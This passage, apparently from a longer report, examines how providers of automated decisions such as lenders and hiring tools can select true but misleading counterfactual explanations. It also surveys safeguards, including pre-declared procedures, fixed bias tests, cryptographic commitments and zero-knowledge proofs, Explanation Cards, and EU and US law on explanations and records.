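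The vendor of the speed agent would prefer the second rulebook. If it can choose the rulebook after the accident, it can present a complete log, correctly graded causes and a successful replay for each cause, and still reach the verdict it wanted. Rechecking the replays would not reveal the problem, because the replays are correct.

The list of duties can also influence the causal analysis. Audita treats a missing command as a possible cause only if some agent had a registered duty to send it. If a company omits the duty to halt the robot from the list, the analysis never considers a supervisor's failure to stop it as a possible cause. The hospital example involves the same choice, since a model that includes all 100 doctors makes each of them a cause unless it also represents who was assigned to the patient. Halpern warns that adding assumptions about what is normal gives the modeller "too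 much flexibility", because a suitable choice of assumptions can make any causal claim false.

People's own judgements depend on norms in the same way. In an example from *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen, and later there is a problem that either could have prevented by leaving theirs. Only the professor broke a norm by taking one, and this seems to affect whom people see as the cause. *Causes and Explanations*, which sets out an earlier version of Halpern's definition, calls the choice of model subjective and says it depends partly on the model's purpose. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes that anyone who uses a causal model has to justify it.

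Courts deal with this by letting both sides argue about the standard. Halpern gives the example of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. The doctor's degree of blame may be zero given what he knew, but high given what he should have known. The doctor's lawyer can argue for the first standard and the patient's lawyer for the second. When a company audits its own agents, there may be nobody to argue for a different standard.

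Du and Chen say that every verdict should state the standard behind it, so that a reader can see which standard the investigator applied and try another. But their guarantees hold for any list of duties that an auditor can check against the agents' own messages, so the guarantees don't show that the list was fair or that anyone settled it before the accident. A related test compares an agent's conduct with that of a model agent. Du and Chen explicitly allow the investigator to choose the model agent after the accident, provided that the choice is disclosed, but disclosure would not reveal how many other standards the investigator had tried.

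## Fixing the explanation procedure in advance

An auditor can confirm the claim about €9,000 more income by replaying it, but can't tell from the replay whether the lender chose that claim to avoid mentioning sex. Since selection is hard to detect afterwards, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the provider's choices beforehand. No single measure removes all of these choices, and a provider that loses one can often use another to get the letter it wants.

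### Declaring the procedure

The simplest measure is to make the lender write down and date its explanation specification before it scores any applicants. The specification includes the model, the search method and the ranking rule, as well as the tie-breaking rule and the compute budget, which are easier to forget.

Programs commonly break ties by keeping the first candidate they find. The search order then determines whether the explanation cites income or sex, and in a random search the seed determines that order. Declaring a fixed order solves this. But Hinns and colleagues regard frequent ties as a sign that the ranking rule is too coarse, because the tie-breaking rule then determines most of the choices.

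The compute budget limits how long the search may run. If the lender allows ten seconds, the search gets further on a faster computer, so an auditor with different hardware may get a different counterfactual even when the lender is honest. Hinns and colleagues therefore want the budget stated as a number of model evaluations or search steps. A provider that has to use a time limit should also report its hardware.

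A dated specification prevents the lender from changing its ranking rule after seeing the candidate explanations, but the lender could still try six rules on last year's applications and declare the one whose explanations mention sex least often.

Random seeds give the provider another choice. Suppose 80% of runs of a random search produce a letter that mentions sex. A lender with one run per applicant avoids mentioning sex 20% of the time. If it can try ten seeds and keep the result it likes best, it can avoid mentioning sex about 89% of the time, since $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$. Hinns and colleagues recommend that a policy, not the provider, determine the seeds, for instance through a list declared in advance or a protocol that combines the results of several seeds. But a lender that knows it must use seeds 1 to 10 can still adjust its other settings until those seeds give convenient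 letters, so it is safer to draw the seeds after the lender has fixed everything else.

### Reporting more than one counterfactual

The lender could also report several counterfactuals. Reporting the five best might not help, because all five could be combinations of changes to income and years of work. A better rule would be to report, for each feature, the smallest change in that feature alone that would have altered the decision. The refused woman's letter would then have to mention her sex as well as her income and years of work.

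This works for the lender's short formula, but two findings by Bordt and colleagues show that it won't work everywhere. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, a common type of model had more than 100 counterfactuals for each person, too many to list in a letter. On a breast-cancer dataset, they could not find any counterfactual that changed only one feature for a random forest, although a linear model with a similarly low error rate had many. A list with one entry per feature would be empty for the random forest, and somebody would again have to choose which combinations of changes to report.

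### Putting the same question to every decision

A regulator could instead require the lender to switch the sex entry on every application and report the result, whatever else its letters contain. The lender could then no longer omit that counterfactual.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, turns this idea into a procedure for software that scores job candidates. The auditor divides the features into qualifications and a protected set $P$, which contains attributes such as sex and race and their close proxies. For each candidate $x$, the auditor obtains the score $s(x)$, changes the protected features to the values of the privileged group, and obtains a second score. The difference is

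$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x_{P \to 0})$$

where $x_{P \to 0}$ is the altered candidate. The auditor flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. Every decision gets the same two queries, so nobody picks a counterfactual after seeing the results. The table applies the test to the lender's formula, with male as the privileged value.

| Applicant | Score | Score as male | Shift | Flagged? |
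|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, €35,000, three years' work | 41 | 51 | −10 | Yes |
| Woman, €30,000, two years' work | 34 | 44 | −10 | No |
| Woman, €46,000, three years' work | 52 | 62 | −10 | No |
| Man, €35,000, three years' work | 51 | 51 | 0 | No |

The shift reveals the ten points in every woman's file, even where they did not change the outcome. The man owes his loan to the bonus, but the shift reveals nothing in his file because his record already has the privileged value. To find men like him, an auditor would also have to run the test in the other direction.

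An auditor can fix a question in advance and still choose a bad one. An earlier version of Barach's method measured what share of a score's feature contributions came from protected features. This measure scored 0.265 at identifying the decisions those features had changed, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. It ignored how close each candidate was to the pass mark, so it gave high values to people the system would have rejected anyway.

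The size of the shift scored 0.963 at the same task, but this is less impressive than it sounds because Barach defines a biased decision as one that flips when the protected features change. An auditor who has made both queries already knows which decisions flipped. The tests also used census incomes and the Florida reoffending data, not hiring records.

The main choice still left to the lender is which features go into the protected set, which the test holds fixed. If the lender lists unbroken years of work as a qualification, the test will never change them, even where they act as a proxy for sex. Barach similarly found that correcting the flagged decisions substantially narrowed the gap between groups but did not close it, because the features labelled as qualifications were correlated with protected characteristics.

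### Auditors and sector standards

Letting the auditor generate the counterfactuals takes the choice away from the provider. Bordt and colleagues consider it essential that the auditor design and run the tests, even if the tests resemble ordinary explanation methods. But the provider still controls the system that answers the auditor's queries, and could connect her to a fairer model than the one it uses. An auditor can also search selectively, so she should date her own test plan before she starts.

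Hinns and colleagues go further and propose that whole sectors, such as banking, agree on a specification covering ranking rules, permitted changes, search methods, reporting and the types of model that firms may use. The specification would include the type of model because it affects which counterfactuals are true. In an experiment by Bordt and colleagues, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model of credit risk also worked for another, although both models had made the same decision about the person.

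A shared standard would prevent a single bank from choosing whichever specification suited it, but the banks might influence the standard. If they persuaded whoever writes it that letters should mention only changes applicants can make, every bank's letters would omit sex and still comply with the rules.

### Committing to a secret model

Fixing a procedure in advance is easiest when the company publishes everything, but companies often keep their models confidential. A company could then use one model for its decisions and another for its explanations, or change the model after an audit. Cryptography can prevent this without requiring the company to disclose its model. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposed this approach for automated decisions, and *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer et al., 2025) applies it to explanations.

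The lender first makes a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A simple version has three steps:

1. Before taking any applications, the lender joins the secret numbers in its model to a long random number.
2. It hashes the result and publishes the hash. The random number stops outsiders from guessing possible models and hashing each guess to see whether it matches.
3. If a court or an auditor later needs to see the model, the lender hands over both the model and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash.

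The lender can't substitute another model, because it would need a second one with the same hash.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender prove something about the committed model without revealing it. The proof relies on a public checking program that takes the applicant's application, the decision, the explanation and the published commitment as public inputs, and the model as a secret input. The program accepts only if the model matches the commitment and produces that decision and that explanation. The lender runs the program privately and sends the applicant a short proof that the program accepted, which she can check quickly. An honest lender can always produce a valid proof, while a dishonest one has a negligible chance of doing so. The applicant learns nothing about the model beyond what the decision and the explanation already reveal.

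The system also controls how the seed is chosen. Suppose there are ten possible seeds, numbered 0 to 9. The lender commits to a secret number, say 7, and the applicant then sends a number of her own, say 5. They add the two and keep the last digit, which gives seed 2. Neither can steer the result, because the lender fixed its number before seeing hers and she chose hers without knowing the lender's. Yadav and colleagues use much larger numbers, so trying every seed is impractical. The lender could still pretend that the program had crashed and ask her for another number, so she should keep a record of every number she sends.

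### What the proofs cost and what they leave open

Yadav and colleagues tested their system with LIME rather than counterfactuals. LIME samples points around the applicant's record and fits a simple linear model to the real model's outputs at those points, giving more weight to nearby ones. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. Calculations inside a zero-knowledge proof are slow, so the lender finds the best-fitting linear model outside the proof and then proves only that no other linear model would fit better, which takes less work.

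With neural networks and standard LIME, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. Each proof took at most 0.12 seconds to check and was no larger than 13 KB. At the slowest rate, one such server would need a little over ten days to produce proofs for 10,000 applications, which a bank could afford. The models were fairly small by current standards, and larger ones would need more computation.

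Proving that a counterfactual is valid should take less computation than proving that it was the best result of a declared search. The first proof has to cover only two runs of the model, one on the real application and one on the altered one, while the second has to cover every run in the search. For example, one of the LIME variants in *ExpProof* moves away from the applicant's record in several random directions, a fixed step at a time, until the decision changes, and keeps the nearest point it finds, which is a counterfactual. Yadav and colleagues designed this search to replace an older one that needed too many model runs to prove efficiently.

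The proof guarantees that the lender used the committed model for both the decision and the explanation. This would defeat the online service that invents a second, innocuous model after each decision and explains that one instead. It would also defeat the lender that secretly tries fifty seeds. But the proof doesn't show that the model or the explanation procedure is a good one. Every proof would still be valid if the lender had committed to the formula that favours men and to a rule that keeps sex out of every letter.

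### Stating what an explanation supports

Recipients often draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support, even when the provider followed a sound procedure. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant with $4,000 in her account whose bank tells her that $14,000 would have secured the loan. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply in two years. She assumes that more than $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older won't matter, but both assumptions can be false for a complicated model.

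An Explanation Card is a short text, sent with the explanation, that tells the recipient which of these conclusions are safe. The sample card is for an applicant who was refused a loan by a decision tree using German credit data. It advises the applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutsche Marks in it. The card says this advice also holds for any larger amount, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might change the decision. The last paragraph describes similar applicants who would get the same advice.

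The mathematical condition behind the card is stability. A counterfactual $x_C$ is stable if it lies inside a box of cases that the model would all approve. In symbols, there are lower limits $l$ and upper limits $u$ with $l < x_C < u$, and

$$f(x) \ge t \quad \text{for all } x \text{ with } l < x < u$$

where $f$ is the score and $t$ the pass mark. Günther and colleagues define a similar box around the applicant's original record, within which the same suggested change would always work. They prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of box gives no reliable information about how the model behaves. The card states how large the boxes are. If a lender's model approved women with three years' work only between €36,000 and €36,500, the card would have to tell the applicant that the approval ends at €36,500.

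Stability conflicts with reporting the smallest change. The €9,000 raise takes the refused woman to exactly 50, so any box around that point contains cases that fall just short, and strictly speaking the counterfactual is not stable. A raise of €10,000 takes her to 51, and the lender could then promise approval for any income above €44,500 with more than two years and nine months of work. The larger figure is more useful as advice because it leaves a margin, but an auditor checking whether the lender reported the smallest change would still need the smaller one.

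Cards could also help with the inference test by stating, for instance, that a letter about income doesn't show whether sex affected the decision. The sample card has no such statement because its purpose is to give advice. Since the provider writes the card, it can leave out a warning that would hurt its own interests unless somebody else sets the template. But a card does contain more claims that an auditor can test, such as a statement that housing makes no difference, which is easy to check by replay. Günther and colleagues leave the question of whether cards reduce misunderstandings to future studies.

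### Whether explanations are worth fixing

Bordt and colleagues doubt that better procedures can make explanations trustworthy between parties with opposing interests. They argue that an explanation builds trust if the recipient can test it and the two sides keep dealing with each other, so that the provider would eventually face consequences for lying. A loan applicant usually has no way to test the explanation and may never deal with the bank again. An examiner acting for her would have to query the model to check the explanation, and could use that access to test the decisions directly instead.

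Zero-knowledge proofs weaken one step of this argument, because an applicant can now check that an explanation came from the right model without querying it. Otherwise she would have to compare many decisions and explanations, which no single applicant can realistically collect. Yadav and colleagues present their system as a response to Bordt and colleagues for this reason. But the proof establishes only that the provider computed the explanation correctly. It doesn't resolve the deeper objection that many explanations are equally correct and nothing in the model makes one of them right. A specification settles the choice by convention, which is enough to catch a provider that departs from it but doesn't make the chosen counterfactual any truer than the others.

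Barach's audit fits the recommendation to test decisions directly, and its test results are also counterfactual explanations that an applicant could use, such as "Your score would have been 51 if you had been male." The objection is therefore much weaker against explanations that result from a fixed test than against those that the provider selects.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call common explanation methods "insincere-by-design" and compare them to a court clerk explaining to a prisoner why the judge refused him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner he was refused because he lacks one. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether it influenced the judge, and he could just as well have picked another pattern,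 such as that they were all wearing blue T-shirts.

They mainly criticise LIME and a similar method, SHAP, which approximate the real model with a simpler one. A cryptographic proof that LIME ran correctly doesn't answer their objection, because it is like proving that the clerk read the list accurately. The objection applies less to valid counterfactuals, because they describe the real model. But a lender that looks through many true counterfactuals for one it likes behaves much like the clerk.

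Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly. In their invented example, a law school fits two models to 150 applicants. A linear rule based on test scores and grades makes nine mistakes, and a small neural network makes six. A rejected applicant can work out exactly which scores would have been enough from the linear rule, but not from the network. Because simple models are sometimes less accurate, Babic and Cohen oppose requiring them everywhere. They tentatively support banning opaque models in some cases where democratic freedoms or procedural justice are at stake.

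An interpretable model doesn't prevent selection by itself, as the lender's short formula shows. The refused woman needs to see the formula. The ten points for men would then be obvious, and she would hardly need an explanation. Bordt and colleagues also expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

Another response is to stop requiring explanations to give the actual reasons for a decision. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that a bank owes a refused applicant a legitimate reason that fits the data, even if that reason did not produce the refusal. Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a racist judge who gives Black defendants harsh sentences and cites their lack of remorse each time, but never uses that reason against white defendants. Each sentence has an acceptable justification, so the discrimination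 is visible only when the judge's decisions are compared.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu have since moved closer to Hadfield's position in *Justifiability and AI* (2026). They still favour interpretable models but concede that these are hard to build for data such as text and images. They now argue that people subject to automated decisions really need a right to a justification, meaning reasons why the decision was acceptable, even if somebody supplies them afterwards.

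On its own, that standard would allow the lender's letter, because a low income is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. But Babic and colleagues also require a justification to hold up given the overall pattern of outcomes. In their example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The policy may still be justified if the white patients were sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital was worse at recognising illness in Black patients. Under this requirement, the lender would have to justify approving 25 men but only 15 women with identical records, which a letter about one woman's income can't do.

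## What the law requires of explanations and records

Babic and colleagues would make the lender justify its overall pattern of approvals. Most legal duties to explain a decision require less. A law can require an explanation to be true, to cover the most important factors, or only to be clear enough for the recipient to understand. The letter about €9,000 more income is both true and clear, so it is unlawful only where the law also limits what a lender may leave out.

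### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. Lawyers long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

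The case began when a mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that this information did not match the facts.

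The Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described, it had to explain how it reached the real result. This should rule out presenting a surrogate model as if it were the system that made the decision.

The explanation must also be intelligible. According to the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and easy to follow. For profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell the woman how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment doesn't use the term. The Court of Justice offered it as one acceptable form and did not say which changes a company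 must report or who chooses them.

The judgment does limit what a company can leave out, because the explanation must let the person understand which of her personal data the system used. A letter to the refused woman that mentions only income would fail this test, because the lender's formula also used her sex. But the lender could list income, years of work and sex as inputs and still give a counterfactual only for income. She would then know that the formula used her sex, but not that changing it would have got her the loan. A national court might ask for more, but the judgment does not clearly require it.

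She would also struggle to check what the lender told her. In the Austrian case, an expert advised the Vienna court that the woman needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her verify these, the agency would also have had to supply a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked whether the right to an explanation extends that far. The answer from Luxembourg requires the explanation to describe what really happened, but does not require the company to supply enough information for the recipient to prove it. (She has a separate right to check that the personal data themselves are correct.)

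### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing anything more. The Court of Justice held that a company making this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because access must be decided case by case.

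Under the judgment, a lender may therefore be able to keep its formula secret from the refused woman, but not from the authority or court that must decide how much to disclose to her. The judgment doesn't require that body to test the explanation, though a body with the formula and her data could easily do so.

### Explanations and logs under the AI Act

The GDPR right does not cover decisions that an employee really makes with a system's help. The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap for the systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk, official text) lets an affected person ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

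A duty to give the main elements comes closer than the GDPR to requiring a representative explanation. If the refused woman's sex decided the outcome, a letter that omits it arguably omits a main element. But the article does not define a main element, and the lender is the first to judge what counts as one. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026), in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, reads this as giving the GDPR precedence where both could apply. BEUC wants official guidelines requiring explanations to help people recognise a breach and complain about it, and warns that without them the right could become a pure formality.

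The Act's record-keeping rule is even less specific. *Article 12*, also on the AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their life. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the three purposes of these logs: helping to identify risks and substantial modifications, supporting monitoring after the system goes on the market, and letting its users monitor how it operates. The purposes do not include reconstructing a decision about a particular person. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems, so a credit-scoring log could comply without recording everything needed to replay a decision. Other articles require companies to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, so the logs may no longer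 exist when an applicant complains after a year.

None of this helps an applicant in December 2026, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including Article 12. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

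The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since August 2026, but the rule that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply yet. In a presentation on the proposed delay, which the Council of the European Union circulated as *Omnibus VII* (2025), the European Commission explained that duties like Article 86 may already apply but have no practical effect, since no system yet counts as high-risk.

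Some systems will remain exempt after December 2027. If a lender puts its scoring model into service before that date, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private lender that doesn't significantly change its model's design could avoid Articles 12 and 86 indefinitely.

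The lender's formula might not fall under the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A short formula that people wrote by hand probably doesn't do that, but a model that learned the same ten-point bonus from past decisions would. The GDPR applies to both because it covers automated decisions regardless of how the system was built.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

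The United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and that the lender may not omit any principal reason.

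On paper, this is stricter about omissions than the European rules, but the commentary lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. A lender that uses a scoring system may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or just above the pass mark. It may instead compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, or use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either. The table applies both methods to the refused woman, using invented averages.

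| Part of the score | Her points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 35 | 38 | 45 |
| Years worked | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Bonus for men | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The applicant is 6 points behind people near the pass mark on sex, 3 on income and 1 on years of work. Compared with all applicants, she is 10 points behind on income, 4 on sex and 2 on years of work. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, though according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help. A lender that prefers to give only one reason could therefore use the comparison with all applicants and write "income". An examiner might object that sex was also a principal reason, but the commentary doesn't specify how far down the ranking the principal reasons extend.

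The letter need not contain a counterfactual either. The commentary lets a lender name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant, so she may never learn that she was €9,000 short. An American lender is unlikely to use such a formula, because the same Act prohibits sex discrimination in lending and Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about sex. A more realistic formula would use a proxy for sex, such as unbroken years of work, and the lender could truthfully name that factor in the letter without revealing its effect on women as a group.

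In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) treat counterfactuals and principal reasons as two versions of the same kind of explanation, one that highlights some features and withholds the rest. Both require ranking features measured in different units, but the lender's data don't show how hard it would be for a particular applicant to earn more or to work longer. The law mostly leaves that judgement to the lender.

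"The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons" describes lenders' power to choose which reasons to disclose as unchecked, and finds a paradox in explanations meant to respect people's autonomy. To select the most useful reasons for an applicant, the lender has to make assumptions about her life and goals, or learn more about them. Disclosing more reasons would leave more of the choice to her, but would also reveal more of the model, which lenders usually want to keep hidden. This is a strong argument against treating a list of principal reasons as a neutral summary, but it doesn't show that lenders generally abuse their discretion.

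The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has applied these duties to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it rejected the defence that an algorithm was too complicated for the lender to identify the specific reasons for a decision. In 2023 it warned lenders not to pick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form if that item does not accurately describe the real reason. The circulars only interpret the law, so the bureau can withdraw them without changing it. The requirements of specificity and accuracy come from the Act, the regulation and its commentary, none of which makes an exception for models that a lender cannot explain.

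### Group statistics in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses, but it doesn't have to tell a rejected candidate why the tool scored her badly.

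The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the combinations of the two. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. If the hundred loan applicants in the earlier example had been job candidates, the tool would have selected 25 of 50 men and 15 of 50 women:

$$\frac{15/50}{25/50} = \frac{0.30}{0.50} = 0.60$$

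The employer would have to publish this ratio no matter how carefully it chose its explanations. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

An auditor can't tell from an impact ratio of 0.60 what caused the gap. The ten-point bonus would produce that ratio, but so could a real difference in the candidates' qualifications, and the law doesn't require the auditor to test for the bonus by changing the sex entry. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.60 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may still face a discrimination claim. The audit relies on records that come largely from employers, and an employer using a tool for the first time may rely on an audit of other employers' data.

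### Ordering a replay or demanding the alternatives

None of these laws mentions replay validation, but some give authorities powers that could serve the same purpose. The table shows what each law provides and whether the lender's letter about income could comply with it. For New York, the lender is assumed to be an employer scoring candidates.

| Law | Could an authority obtain a replay? | Could it demand the unreported counterfactuals? | Could the letter comply? |
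|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably, through its power to demand information | Yes, if it needs them for its work | Probably, if the letter also lists sex as an input |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, as technical testing of the system | Less clearly | Doubtful, if sex was a main element |
| US credit law | Possibly, during an examination or investigation | Yes, if records exist and are relevant | Yes, if sex does not count as a principal reason |
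| Local Law 144 | Not as part of the required audit | Not as part of the required audit | The law requires no such letter |

The GDPR gives data protection authorities the broadest access. It lets an authority obtain from a company "all information necessary for the performance of its tasks", as quoted by the Court of Justice. An authority investigating whether a lender gave a misleading explanation could reasonably ask for the model, the applicant's data and the history of the search, then run the replay itself.

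The AI Act is more explicit about testing. An equality body or another authority that protects fundamental rights can request the documents that the Act requires. If these are not enough to establish whether a breach has occurred, Article 77 lets it ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, to organise technical tests of the system. Those tests could include switching the sex entry on every file. However, the article doesn't mention reconstructing a past decision, so an authority might test a newer version of the system than the one that made the decision. Under Article 74, the market surveillance authority can obtain source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. Some countries also have no authority to ask yet. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that several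 had still to appoint authorities for certain AI systems.

Privacy rules can restrict a replay that concerns race or health. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union extended the AI Act's permission to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A company relying on that permission may not let other parties access the data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. A lender could therefore test its own system for racial bias, but could not use this permission to give an outside auditor the data for a later check. Sex is not one of the GDPR's special categories of data, so these limits would not prevent the replay that the refused woman needs.

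American regulators can examine the lenders they supervise, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can demand documents and written answers in an investigation. Regulation B requires lenders to keep an applicant's form, the information they used to assess it and their statement of reasons, generally for 25 months, but it does not expressly require them to keep a working copy of the model. None of the four laws expressly requires a lender to set its explanation procedure in advance or to record the counterfactuals it found and discarded, so even an authority with every power in the table may be unable to get the search history because the lender never kept one.
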